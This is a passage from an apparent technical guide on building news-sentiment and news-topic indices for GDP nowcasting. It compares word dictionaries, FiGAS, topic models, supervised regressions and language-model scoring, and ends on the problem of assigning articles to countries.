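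Searching only headlines and first paragraphs, as Signal AI did, avoids most passing mentions. An index builder can also exclude phrases such as "avoid a recession" and "the Great Recession". Each exclusion needs checking by hand, because an article containing "unlikely to avoid a recession" should still count.

Recession counts also contain very little information about growth in ordinary quarters, and no exclusion can fix this. Ferrari and Le Mezo's index has an average of 0.218 and a standard deviation of 0.470. Because the index cannot go below zero and its standard deviation is more than twice its average, it must be close to zero most of the time, with occasional large spikes. It can separate a crisis from normal times, but it is little help in telling growth of 0.1% from growth of 0.4%, which is what a nowcaster has to do in most quarters.

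### Scoring an article with a dictionary

A tone index can move in both directions. In its simplest form, a program looks up every word of an article in a dictionary and computes

$$\text{net score}=\frac{\text{positive words}-\text{negative words}}{\text{all words}}$$

A 400-word article with 14 positive and 22 negative words scores (14 − 22)/400, or −2%. This is the average word score when each positive word counts as 1, each negative word as −1 and every other word as 0. The average also works for dictionaries with finer scores, such as −0.3 for a mildly negative word.

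*Measuring News Sentiment* (Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson, 2020) compares how closely net scores from three widely used dictionaries matched human ratings of 800 economic news articles. A rank correlation of 1 means that the scores and the ratings put the articles in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Dictionary | Written for | Positive and negative words | Rank correlation with human ratings |
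|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard General Inquirer | General English | 3,626 | 0.27 |
| Loughran–McDonald | Company reports | 2,707 | about 0.44 |
| Hu–Liu | Online reviews | 6,786 | about 0.44 |

The Harvard dictionary has more words than Loughran and McDonald's but does much worse, partly because it treats words like "tax", "costs", "capital" and "liability" as negative. An article about a tax cut may therefore get a negative score just for naming its subject. The Hu–Liu list is not specific to economics, but its size makes up for that. Combining it with Loughran and McDonald's list improved the match, while adding the Harvard list as well made it worse.

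Even combined, the three dictionaries score only 9.1% of the words in the news articles, or about 36 words in a 400-word article. If each of those words were positive or negative at random, with equal probability, the difference between the two counts would typically be around 6 words, or 1.5% of the article. The −2% in the example above is therefore not much larger than chance variation. An average over 100 such articles would vary by only about 0.15%, so the method can work for an index even though it is unreliable for a single article.

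#### Negation and context

A plain word count treats "good" and "not good" alike. Shapiro and colleagues therefore multiply a word's score by −1 if any of the three words before it is a negation. Vader, a free program for scoring social media posts, multiplies by −0.74 instead, on the grounds that "not good" is less negative than "good" is positive.

The rule modestly improved results with every dictionary tested, but sentences where it fails are easy to find. In "output did not, despite lower interest rates, recover", the rule misses the negation because "not" is too far from "recover". In "growth is not only strong but rising", it wrongly counts "strong" as negative.

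Many economic words can be positive or negative, depending on what they describe. One article in the sample welcomed a drop in mortgage rates, but the dictionaries counted "drop" as negative. Economic journalists often use "rise", "fall", "high" and "low", which cause the same problem, so the dictionaries give a fall in unemployment the same score as a fall in exports.

### The San Francisco Fed index

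Shapiro and colleagues built the index that became the San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index*. Their original corpus contained 238,685 articles from 16 American newspapers, published between January 1980 and April 2015. They kept articles of at least 200 words that the LexisNexis archive had tagged as mainly about the American economy. They also required a word such as "said", "told" or "reported", because articles that quote people tend to use more emotional language.

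Since the existing dictionaries left most words without a score, the authors made a new one from the news articles themselves. They first had a program label every sentence as positive, neutral or negative, using Vader with the Loughran–McDonald and Hu–Liu words added. Then they checked how often each word appeared in positive and negative sentences. Their measure of association between a word $w$ and a class of sentences $c$ is its pointwise mutual information:

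$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

This is above zero if the word and the class occur together more often than they would by chance. A word's score is its PMI with positive sentences minus its PMI with negative ones. The term $p(w)$ cancels out, which leaves

$$S(w)=\log\frac{p(w,\text{positive})\;p(\text{negative})}{p(w,\text{negative})\;p(\text{positive})}$$

Suppose positive and negative sentences are equally common, and a word appears in 30 positive and 90 negative ones. Its score is $\log(30/90)$, or about −1.1, before all scores are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A word that appears in one positive and three negative sentences gets the same score from only four occurrences, so the scores of rare words are noisy. Mistakes by the program that labelled the sentences can also affect the new dictionary's scores. If the program marks sentences about a "drop in mortgage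 rates" as negative, the word "mortgage" will get a more negative score.

The final model takes a word's score from the first of three sources that contains it: the Loughran–McDonald list, the Hu–Liu list, then the new dictionary. With the negation rule, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, the highest of the dictionary models. However, its prediction errors were not significantly different from those of a simpler model with the two existing lists and the negation rule, so someone building a similar index could reasonably start with the simpler one.

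#### Allowing for changes in the mix of articles

Some newspapers are gloomier than others, and editorials differ in tone from news reports. Suppose the average tone of articles is −1% in one paper and −3% in another. With equal numbers of articles, the overall average is −2%. If the gloomier paper's share of the articles rises to 75%, the average falls to −2.5%, although neither paper's tone has changed.

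Shapiro and colleagues remove this effect with a regression in which the articles are the observations:

$$s_a=f_{t(a)}+f_{p(a),j(a)}+\varepsilon_a$$

Here $s_a$ is the net score of article $a$, $f_{p(a),j(a)}$ is the usual tone of its type $p$ (editorial or ordinary article) in newspaper $j$, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the part the regression doesn't explain. The term $f_{t(a)}$ is common to all articles from the same month, and its estimated values form the monthly index. An article in a newspaper with a negative tone therefore lowers the index only if it is more negative than usual for that newspaper.

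The regression also largely prevents the jumps that can occur in the policy uncertainty index when a newspaper enters or leaves the archive, as long as each newspaper's usual tone stays the same. It would not correct for a newspaper that became gloomier after a change of owner.

### FiGAS: scoring only the words about the topic

A net score for a whole article combines the tone of everything the article discusses. A report on a strong economy and a collapsing bank may come out neutral, which describes neither. Sergio Consoli, Luca Barbaglia and Sebastiano Manzan developed Fine-Grained, Aspect-based Sentiment (FiGAS) to avoid this. The method is aspect-based because it scores only words connected with a chosen topic, and fine-grained because the scores can take any value between −1 and 1.

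Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, applied FiGAS to 6.6 million articles from six American newspapers, covering 1980 to 2019. It works in six steps:

1. **Find a topic word.** The researcher lists the terms for each topic. For the general state of the economy there is only one, "economy". The list for manufacturing includes combinations such as "industrial production" and "factory output".
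2. **Check the place.** The program looks for the location that the text mentions most often and drops text about other countries.
3. **Parse the grammar.** Language software labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and works out which words depend on which. Eight rules then select the words that describe the topic. In "stronger industrial production" it is the adjective, and in "the economy suffered a slowdown" it is the object of the verb.
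4. **Look up the scores.** The dictionary contains 3,181 terms. Fifteen people rated them from −1 to 1: ten professional annotators, the three authors and two of their colleagues.
5. **Combine the scores.** The word closest to the topic word counts fully, and its tone determines how the other words count.
6. **Reverse the sign where necessary.** The program does this if it finds a negation, or if the topic word itself is negative, like "unemployment".

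The fifth step matters for phrases such as "more vulnerable". The dictionary scores "vulnerable" as negative and "more" as positive, so adding the two scores would make "more vulnerable" less negative than "vulnerable". FiGAS instead treats "more" as strengthening the negative word, which makes the score more negative.

The sixth step handles phrases like "increasing unemployment". The dictionary lists "increasing" as a positive word, but the program makes its score negative here because it describes unemployment.

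The sentence from *La Tribune* about the French and Italian recessions shows the whole procedure. With "economy" as the topic and France as the place, the program selects only the first half of the sentence, which describes the French economy's worst recession since 1968. It identifies "experience", "worst" and "recession" as the words that describe the topic, and combines their scores into −0.98, almost the lowest score possible.

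Barbaglia and colleagues show a limitation with another example, a sentence about the American manufacturing sector carrying the brunt of a global economic slowdown. The grammatical path leads from "manufacturing sector" through the neutral verb "carry" to "brunt", which scores −0.125, so the sentence also scores −0.125. "Slowdown" adds nothing to the score, although it is the main reason the news is bad.

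#### When a score has the wrong sign

Analyzing grammar does not solve the problem of mortgage rates either. In the FiGAS dictionary "interest" is positive and "rate" is neutral, so the program treats "interest rate" as positive. "Increase" is also positive, so news of an interest rate rise raises the monetary policy index. In the European version of the study, the index broadly rose and fell with central bank rates.

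Barbaglia and colleagues acknowledge that scoring rate rises as positive is debatable, since higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers. They argue that it does little harm in a forecasting regression, where a negative coefficient can correct the sign. That is true if each index enters the regression separately, but averaging the six topic indices into one would make the monetary policy index partly cancel out the others. Anyone looking at a chart of the monetary policy index could also mistake a series of rate rises for good economic news.

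#### Past, present and future

FiGAS can also detect the tense of the verb connected with the topic word. The American study has 24 indices, one for each combination of six topics and four categories (past, present, future and no verb). The future-tense economy index was statistically significant for long-range GDP forecasts. For nowcasts, the past-tense economy index was typically significant at the 10% level.

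This makes sense, since an article about what the economy has just done should help more with estimating the current quarter than an article about next year. The paper's tests correct for the many forecast horizons, but with 24 indices, a few plausible patterns could still arise by chance.

The grammar rules work only for English. Barbaglia and colleagues translated their European articles before scoring them, while Medina Magro and Saiz use dictionaries in the original languages.

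### Adding up a day's news

After scoring, there may be hundreds of sentences for a single day. FiGAS adds up their scores, so the daily figure depends on both the tone of the news and the amount of it. Here are three invented days:

| Day | Sentences | Average score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.20 | −2 |
| 2 | 40 | −0.05 | −2 |
| 3 | 40 | −0.20 | −8 |

Day 1 had little economic news, and it was fairly bad. Day 2 had a lot, and it was close to neutral. The sum is −2 on both days, so the two cannot be distinguished from the index alone. Day 3 had a lot of bad news, and its sum is four times as large as day 1's, though the average tone is the same.

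Barbaglia and colleagues deliberately included volume. During the 2008–09 crisis, newspapers wrote a great deal about banks, most of it negative, which pushed the American financial sector index far below its level in earlier recessions. An average would have missed the increase in coverage. But a sum also changes when newspapers grow or shrink. If an archive added a second set of papers just like the first, every value would double.

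One way round this is to divide the sum by the number of all articles published that day. If $n$ is the number of sentences on the topic, $\bar{s}$ their average score and $N$ the number of all articles, the result is

$$\frac{n\bar{s}}{N}=\frac{n}{N}\times\bar{s}$$

This is a count index multiplied by a tone index. It still reacts to heavier coverage but no longer to the size of the newspapers. Saving $n$, $N$ and $\bar{s}$ as separate series would also be sensible, so that a forecaster can see which of them moved.

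Multiplying count by tone gives zero when the tone is neutral, however much news there is. A day with 100 very good and 100 very bad sentences gets the same score as a day with no economic news.

### Smoothing the daily series

Daily indices are very noisy. Baker and colleagues also produce a daily policy uncertainty index, from an archive of about 1,500 American newspapers. FRED's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* gives these values for five days in September 2026:

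| Date | Index |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 September | 195 |
| Saturday 5 September | 648 |
| Sunday 6 September | 710 |
| Monday 7 September | 466 |
| Tuesday 8 September | 264 |

The index more than tripled in a day, then fell most of the way back by Tuesday. The three high values fall on the Labor Day weekend, when newspapers publish fewer articles and probably a different mix of them. A forecaster who used Sunday's figure would have seen signs of a crisis, though the holiday perhaps caused most of the rise. Averaging the daily index over whole months removes much of this noise, and the result has a correlation of 0.85 with the monthly index from ten newspapers.

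There are two common ways to smooth a daily series. Barbaglia and colleagues use a moving average of 30 days in their American study, which gives each of those days the same weight. The San Francisco Fed's index never drops a day completely, but gives older days less and less weight. As Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*, explain, an article becomes 5% less relevant with each day that passes. If $s_t$ is the raw score on day $t$, the smoothed index is

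$$I_t=0.95\,I_{t-1}+0.05\,s_t$$

Today's news has a weight of 5%, yesterday's 4.75%, and news from two weeks ago about half of today's weight. If the noise on different days is unrelated, both methods reduce it to between 16% and 18% of its original size. They differ in how fast they respond. This is how much of a sudden, permanent change in tone each one shows:

| Days of news since the change | 30-day moving average | San Francisco Fed's weights |
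|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23% | 30% |
| 14 | 47% | 51% |
| 30 | 100% | 79% |
| 60 | 100% | 95% |

The declining weights react faster than the 30-day moving average in the first two weeks, but take much longer to show the full change. In the moving average, a day of extreme news drops out all at once 30 days later, so the index jumps even though nothing has happened. A 30-day window also contains some days of the week five times and others four times. A 28-day window contains each four times, so weekend effects cancel out.

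Both methods use only past days. A centred average, which also includes the following days, would look better on a chart of past recessions, but nobody could have computed it at the time.

Buckman and colleagues report that their results are not very sensitive to the exact rate of 5%. The smoothed index began to fall in January 2020, two months before consumer surveys did, but not all of that lead was due to the pandemic. Buckman and colleagues attribute a temporary fall in the first half of January to hostilities between the United States and Iran. Articles about the coronavirus only started around 20 January, and by late March 95% of economic news articles mentioned it.

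### From days to months

Most forecasting models use monthly values, which can be calculated by averaging the daily scores or by averaging all the articles in the month. Suppose 200 articles on a Wednesday have an average score of −0.1, and 20 articles on the following Sunday have an average of −0.6. The average of the two daily scores is −0.35, while the average over all 220 articles is about −0.15. Weighting by article is usually better for an index of average tone, since it stops a few weekend articles from counting as much as a full weekday's news. The monthly regression of Shapiro and colleagues weights by article automatically.

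In their European study, Barbaglia and colleagues average the daily FiGAS sums within each month, then standardise each index to a mean of zero and a variance of one. This puts Germany and Spain on the same scale, but zero now represents a country's average tone over the period rather than neutral wording. Economic news tends to be negative. In the sample of Shapiro and colleagues, human readers rated more articles below neutral than above it. A month with slightly negative wording can therefore have a standardised score above zero, and may well be a month of good growth.

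## Indices learned from data: topic models, regressions and language models

Economists who use a word list decide in advance which words count and how much. They can also estimate this from data. A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same articles, without using economic figures. A supervised regression gives words the weights that would have predicted past GDP well. A language model is already trained on a large amount of other text, so it can score a whole article.

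### Topic models

The most common topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003. It describes each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word, and each article as a mixture of topics. If topic $k$ makes up a share $\theta_{mk}$ of article $m$ and gives word $w$ the probability $\phi_{kw}$, the probability that any one word in the article is $w$ is

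$$P(w\mid m)=\sum_{k}\theta_{mk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

Suppose an article is 70% monetary policy and 30% oil, and the word "rate" has a probability of 2% in the monetary policy topic and 0.1% in the oil topic. A word picked at random from the article then has a 1.43% chance of being "rate" (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1%).

Software estimates the shares and the probabilities by looking for values that make the actual articles likely. The researcher chooses the number of topics and later names each one based on its most probable words.

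#### A daily index for Norway

Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, fitted 80 topics to 459,745 articles that Norway's largest business newspaper, *Dagens Næringsliv*, published between 1988 and 2014. Among them were monetary policy, oil production and fishing. Thorsrud turned the topics into daily series in three steps:

1. Merge all of a day's articles into one document and estimate the share of each topic in it. The shares add up to one.
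2. For each topic, find the article that day which the topic describes best. Subtract its share of negative words from its share of positive words, and multiply the topic's share by the result.
3. Average each series over the past 60 days, remove its linear trend and standardise it.

The second step is necessary because a topic share has no sign. Newspapers may write a lot about oil because the industry is booming or because it is collapsing. If oil has a share of 5% and the chosen article has a net score of −2%, the signed value is −0.1%.

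This method of finding the sign is rather fragile because it relies on one article per topic per day and on 79 Norwegian words adapted from the Harvard list, which matched human ratings poorly in English. Averaging over 60 days removes some of the noise but makes the series slower to respond to changes.

Thorsrud then combined the 20 topics most correlated with GDP growth in a dynamic factor model, which assumes that many series share one unobserved component:

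$$x_{i,t}=z_{i,t}\,a_t+e_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the series for topic $i$ on day $t$, $a_t$ is the daily business-cycle index, $z_{i,t}$ is the topic's link to the index (its loading) and $e_{i,t}$ is the part of the series specific to the topic. Thorsrud adds GDP as another series and treats its growth in a quarter as the sum of unobserved daily growth rates, each equal to $a_t$ plus an error.

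The loadings can change over time, and the model sets a loading to zero whenever it falls below a threshold, so a topic can matter in some years and drop out in others. The monetary policy topic contributed almost throughout, while the stock market topic often dropped out but returned around the dot-com bust. Users can split a change in the index into contributions from each topic. In the 2008–09 recession, for example, a topic about credit and loans pulled the index down strongly.

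#### How well the Norwegian index finds recessions

Thorsrud tested whether the index could distinguish recessions from expansions. It flagged about 80% of recession days and wrongly flagged about 25% of expansion days. Its summary score, on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.85 and 0.87 for four datings of Norwegian recessions.

Thorsrud calls the classification almost perfect, but the false alarms matter because expansions last much longer than recessions. If 100 out of 600 days fell in a recession, the index would flag 80 of them and 125 of the other 500 days, so most of its recession signals would be wrong.

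The gain from using news topics also depended on changing loadings. With them, the news index scored 20% higher on average than both the same index with constant loadings and an index built from share prices and interest rates, which scored about the same as each other.

None of this measures nowcast accuracy. Thorsrud selected the 20 topics and estimated the model with data for the whole period, and the daily index is constructed to add up to actual GDP growth, apart from an error. Some agreement with recession dates was therefore guaranteed. Thorsrud notes that a real-time forecasting experiment would be a different and perhaps more important test.

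#### News against a standard data set

*News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting* (Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud, 2020) compares news with FRED-MD, a widely used database of more than 100 monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, prices and financial markets. The paper reduces 22.5 million articles from the Dow Jones archive to 80 monthly topic shares.

They estimated the topics from articles published between 1985 and 1995 and never updated them, so that later news could not influence them. They then made forecasts for 1996 to early 2020 using real-time vintages, the data as they stood at the time. They applied the same three methods to each data set: a lasso, which drops most variables; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; and a regression on a few common factors.

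News was better than FRED-MD in seven of nine comparisons for consumption, while FRED-MD was better in all nine for investment. The two did not differ significantly for GDP. This is quite a good result for news, since FRED-MD contains the figures forecasters normally rely on.

Relative RMSEs give a less favourable picture of the GDP nowcasts. These are the figures for the current quarter, by the month in which the nowcast was made:

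| Nowcast of | Benchmark | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Its own past growth | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Investment | Its own past growth | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GDP | Its own past growth | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GDP | Professional forecasters | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The improvements over forecasts based on past growth are statistically significant only for consumption. For GDP, news reduced the RMSE by 2% to 7%, but the news-based forecasts had errors more than a third larger than those of the professional forecasters in a long-running American survey. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of news-based forecasts because they come from whichever of the three methods performed best.

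To remove that advantage, Ellingsen and colleagues also combined the news and FRED-MD forecasts, using weights based only on earlier errors. For much of 2002 to 2020, the news models received more than half the weight for GDP in the first month of the quarter. News was most useful early because its nowcasts barely improved as the quarter went on, while the FRED-MD nowcasts improved more.

Adding tone with Thorsrud's method made the consumption forecasts worse and left the GDP forecasts about the same. The amount of coverage was enough without tone, perhaps because the forecasting methods could learn from the data that more articles about a certain topic usually meant lower growth. Using 40 or 120 topics instead of 80 did not change the main conclusions.

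Bybee, Kelly and colleagues, in *The Structure of Economic News*, also used topic shares without tone. They fitted a topic model to 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2017 and found that the topic shares tracked many measures of economic activity and improved forecasts. A later version of their work, *Business News and Business Cycles*, reports that topic shares explain 25% of the movement in the overall American stock market. That is a large proportion, but part of the link probably comes from the *Journal*'s daily articles about the market itself. The result is also weak evidence of how well topic shares would nowcast GDP.

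### Supervised regressions

Topic models do not use GDP data, so the themes they find may have nothing to do with growth. Supervised learning uses the series to be predicted, such as GDP, to find words that help predict it.

Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019), in *Making text count*, used 489,248 economic, business and financial articles published in the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail* between 1990 and January 2019. They counted 9,660 terms of up to three words in each article and averaged the counts by month. The terms came from existing dictionaries rather than from the articles. Choosing terms that were common in the whole corpus might have added "sub-prime", which nobody before 2007 would have thought to include.

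#### Fitting thousands of words to 36 months

They estimated each model on the previous 36 months, then moved the window forward by a month and estimated it again. With 9,660 terms and 36 observations, an ordinary regression can fit the past perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for forecasting. Ridge regression solves this by penalising large coefficients. It minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(y_{t+h}-\alpha-\sum_j\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

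where $y_{t+h}$ is growth $h$ months ahead, $x_{j,t}$ is the average count of term $j$, $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ pushes all the weights closer to zero. The lasso penalises $|\beta_j|$ instead of $\beta_j^2$, which makes many weights exactly zero. Kalamara and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two penalties and three methods that allow non-linear effects: random forests, support vector machines and neural networks.

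#### Results

The forecasts were for three, six and nine months ahead, so they are not strictly nowcasts. The first benchmark used only the latest available value of the series being forecast. The second added two factors that summarised 33 economic series, including output, retail sales and business expectations.

A neural network using text from the *Daily Mail* forecast monthly GDP three months ahead with an RMSE of 0.80, about a third lower than the simple benchmark's 1.19. Many of the other machine learning forecasts also reduced the RMSE by 30% or more, and the gains were similar against the benchmark with factors.

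Ready-made text measures rarely beat even the simple benchmark by 20%, and they lost most of their advantage when the factors were added. Turrell and colleagues therefore conclude that news improves such forecasts only with supervised machine learning.

Neural networks and ridge regression did best. The lasso performed about the same with and without text, which suggests it gave the text almost no weight. Useful information in news seems to be spread thinly over many words, so a method that keeps only a few words loses most of that information.

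Some of the 486 combinations of method, newspaper, horizon and target series would look good by chance. At the 10% significance level, 86 beat the benchmark with factors, compared with about 24 expected if text were useless. The combinations overlap a great deal, so they are not 486 independent tests, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

A bigger limitation is that most of the improvement in GDP forecasts came from the 2008–09 crisis. Kalamara and colleagues see this as a strength, since forecasting mistakes do the most harm in a crisis. However, the period contains only one crisis of that size, and newspapers may describe the next one in different words. The average reduction in RMSE is also a poor guide to the gain in an ordinary quarter.

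This method also produces a forecast rather than an index. The weights change every month, so a chart of the weighted word counts would mix changes in the news with changes in the weights. Anyone who wants to publish a series needs to hold the weights constant for at least a year or so at a time.

### Language models

A language model such as ChatGPT can handle sentences that word counts can misclassify, like "output did not, despite lower interest rates, recover". Economists have two main ways to score text with a language model. They can describe the scale in a prompt and ask for a number, which requires no training data, or they can fine-tune the model by adjusting it with examples that people have already labelled.

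#### Scoring with a prompt

de Bondt and Sun, in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, used a prompt to score press releases about the euro area Purchasing Managers' Index (PMI). These releases are not newspaper articles. The company S&P Global surveys about 5,000 firms each month and publishes the results with two pages of commentary, including remarks from the firms. The study therefore tests whether the text that accompanies a survey adds to existing nowcasts, which is a different question from whether newspapers do.

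The prompt told ChatGPT (version 4o) to act as an economic expert and rate activity from −4, for a significant contraction, to +4, for a significant expansion. De Bondt and Sun averaged the scores by quarter and added them to an existing nowcast:

$$\text{GDP growth}_t=\beta\times\text{score}_t+\text{existing nowcast}_t+\varepsilon_t$$

$\beta$ was 0.08 over the whole period when the ECB and national central bank staff projections served as the existing nowcast, so an average score of +2 would raise a nowcast from 0.30% to 0.46%. They also replaced the nowcast with Eurostat's first GDP estimate, so that the score predicts how that estimate will be revised.

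De Bondt and Sun report an average gain of about 20%, excluding 2023 and 2024. In their detailed results for 2016 to 2022, RMSE falls by 17% to 18% against the first GDP estimate, but by only 8% to 9% against the staff projections. The smaller reduction matters more for nowcasters because the staff projections are their relevant benchmark.

In 2023 and 2024, adding the score made the nowcasts worse. One reason is that both benchmarks had exceptionally small errors. For the second quarter of 2024, the latest GDP figure was still the first estimate, so one benchmark's error was zero and could not be improved on. The comparison may become fairer as Eurostat revises the figures. For now, the results for 2016 to 2024 do not show that the score improves the nowcasts. In three of the four comparisons, the nowcasts with the score were significantly worse than the benchmark.

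The score was also weak early in the quarter. Over the full sample, it added significantly to the staff projections only when all three months of press releases were available, but the staff make their projections when only two months are available.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Scores from the basic prompt had a correlation of 0.85 with the PMI, compared with 0.69 for a second prompt that defined activity more broadly to include sales, deliveries and orders. ChatGPT's default settings allow some randomness, so the same press release can get a different score each time. Averaging several scores for each text would reduce this variation.

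ChatGPT's training data includes text written after most of these press releases, so its scores may reflect knowledge of what happened next (look-ahead bias). The prompt included an instruction to "clear all prior contexts", but this cannot remove what a model learned in training.

#### Fine-tuning on newspaper articles

In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) applied language models to newspapers to measure economic policy uncertainty. Baker, Bloom and Davis had asked people to read about 12,000 articles and mark those about policy uncertainty. Hartley used 10,393 of these articles, 70% for training.

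A fine-tuned model first turns an article into a list of numbers $\mathbf{c}$ that represents its content. A final step converts this list into a probability that the article is about policy uncertainty:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$, the constant $b$ and the language model itself so that the probabilities match the human labels. The researcher then chooses a threshold, and articles with probabilities above it count towards the index.

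The original keyword rule found 45% of the articles that people had marked, while the best language model found 82%. A model given only titles did about as well overall as the keyword rule did on full articles, which is useful when an archive charges for the full text.

Hartley also trained models on articles up to 2005, used them to build monthly indices for 2006 to 2012, and compared these with an index based on the human labels. The keyword index had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human-label index. Longformer, a fairly small model designed for long documents, reached 0.70 when counting articles above the threshold and 0.78 when adding up probabilities. The test had only 818 articles, about ten a month, so chance variation in the keyword index probably accounts for part of the gap. An index built from ten full newspapers would be much less noisy.

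Adding up probabilities worked well in this small sample but caused problems in a large archive. If a month has 100 relevant articles with a probability of 0.9 each and 9,900 irrelevant ones with 0.02 each, the relevant articles add 90 to the total and the irrelevant ones add 198, so most of the index comes from irrelevant articles. Counting only articles with a probability above 0.5 would leave just the 100 relevant ones.

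#### A better classifier can give a weaker signal

Hartley then repeated an earlier study of policy uncertainty and American share prices, using data for 1900 to 1950. Share prices tended to fall in months when uncertainty rose on the keyword index, but this link disappeared with the language model's indices.

This seems to be because the language model also picked up calm, routine articles about policy. More than 80% of the articles it selected were neutral. When Hartley kept only the negative ones, the link returned at about its original strength, except with the strictest threshold. That threshold removed much of the coverage of war and foreign affairs, which appears to have produced the link. The indices also came from different newspaper archives, which may explain some of the difference.

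A classifier that matches human labels won't necessarily help predict GDP. People can agree that an article is about the economy, but the number of such articles may not rise or fall with growth. Anyone building an index should therefore test the finished index against GDP, however accurate the classifier is. Neither Hartley nor de Bondt and Sun tested whether a language model's scores of newspaper articles improve a GDP nowcast.

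### Comparing the methods with word lists

The methods differ in what they need and in what happens when someone updates them:

| Method | Data needed besides the articles | What a reader can check | What an update can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | None | Every word that counted | Articles containing the edited words |
| Topic model | None for the topics; GDP or a word list for their sign | The main words in each topic | The topics themselves |
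| Supervised regression | A history of GDP | Each word's weight, but not in a neural network | The weight of every word |
| Language model with a prompt | None | The prompt and the scores, but not the reasons | Every score |
| Fine-tuned language model | Thousands of labelled articles | The labels and the error rates | Every score |

Word lists need by far the least computing, since an ordinary computer can count words in millions of articles. Ellingsen and colleagues left their topics unchanged after 1995 partly because estimating them again would have taken so much computing. The computing a language model needs depends on the amount of text. De Bondt and Sun needed to score only about 200 press releases, while Hartley had 360 million old newspaper articles and chose Longformer because it was as accurate as the larger Llama 3.1 and faster.

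Keywords can cut the cost by selecting articles for the language model to score. But the model then never scores the articles the keywords miss, and finding those was its main advantage in Hartley's test. Using titles for the first selection may miss fewer of them.

Indices built from topic models are the hardest to update. As Kalamara and colleagues point out, a topic may not reappear when researchers estimate the model again, so they cannot reliably join the old and new series. Keeping the original topics avoids this problem, but topics learned from articles up to 1995 cannot include one about Covid-19.

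The provider of a commercial language model can change or withdraw it, so the index builder may not control when to switch models. Suppose the old model gives a set of articles an average score of 0.2 and the new one gives the same articles 0.5. If the builder switches without an adjustment, the index jumps by 0.3 with no change in the news. The builder can score the same year of articles with both models to measure the difference, then adjust the new scores. Rescoring the whole archive is more consistent, but it changes the past values that forecasters used to estimate their nowcasting models. With an open model such as Longformer, the builder can avoid a forced switch by keeping a copy and using it for as long as it works.

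## Building an index for one country, with and without translation

To build an index for one country, economists need a rule for deciding which text is about that country and a scoring method that works in the text's language. FiGAS and the best-known dictionaries work only in English, so economists using French or Italian newspapers have to translate the articles or write new word lists.

### Deciding which country a text is about

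The simplest rule is to assign each article to the country where its newspaper is published, so everything in *La Stampa* counts as news about Italy. This rule catches articles that never name the country, such as one that says "the government expects lower growth" because Italian readers will know which government is meant. But it also counts *La Stampa*'s reports about the American economy as news about Italy.

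Another rule, used by Medina Magro and Saiz, keeps only articles that mention the newspaper's home country. This removes a lot of foreign news, but also domestic articles that don't name the country. Because the rule applies to whole articles, a German newspaper's report on a slowdown in America would pass if it mentioned Germany once.

The third option is named-entity recognition software, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Barbaglia and colleagues use it to find the location, and fall back on the place of publication if the text identifies no country. That fallback makes sense for a national newspaper but not for an international news agency. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, built indices for 19 euro area countries from Reuters News, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*, so they needed a different fallback.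 Their program assigns the article's main location to every sentence that doesn't name another place.

Two examples come from Reuters in 2021. One sentence reports that the Italian economy should grow by more than 6%, and its score of 0.6 goes to Italy because it names the country. The other is about the car industry raising its output by 1.9% and names no place, so its score of 0.49 goes to Germany, the article's main location.

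The main text of the paper describes a stricter rule that keeps only sentences that mention the country directly, which would exclude the car industry sentence. Anyone copying the method has to choose between the two rules. The fallback finds more sentences but makes more mistakes. If the same article turned to China and said "sales there fell by 10%", the fallback would probably attribute the fall to Germany.

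Programs often disagree about which places an article mentions. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) compares GDELT's data with the output of a program written to reproduce it, using 193,550 English articles. For locations, the F1 score, which counts both missed and extra items as errors, was 0.65. If each program listed 100 places, they would have 65 in common. Expanding the list of known place names from about 17,000 to 120,000 hardly changed the score, so missing names were not the main problem. Agreement on countries is probably higher than 0.65, since two programs can pick different cities in the same country. Some of the disagreement may also come from web pages that changed after GDELT processed them.

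### When Brussels counts as Belgium

Babii and colleagues publish the words they use to recognise each country. Several are the names of cities that host international institutions:

| Words on the list | Counted as | What else they may refer to |
|---|---|---|
| "Brussels", "EU capital", "European capital" | Belgium | The European Commission and other EU bodies |
| "Frankfurt" | Germany | The European Central Bank |
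| "Luxembourg" | Luxembourg | The EU's Court of Justice, the European Investment Bank |
| "Vienna" | Austria | OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries |

The last column is inferred from the list, not reported in the paper. Journalists often write "Brussels" when they mean the European Commission. A sentence such as "Brussels expects the euro area economy to shrink" contains a topic word and one location, so Belgium would get a negative score for a forecast about the whole euro area. "European capital" could also match "European capital markets". For Germany, the inflation index is probably the most exposed to this kind of error, because controlling inflation is the ECB's main job.

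The damage depends on how much other news there is about the country. Here is an invented month:

| | Belgium | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about the national economy | 60 | 2,000 |
| Sum of their scores | −3 | −100 |
| Sentences about EU bodies or the ECB | 40 | 100 |
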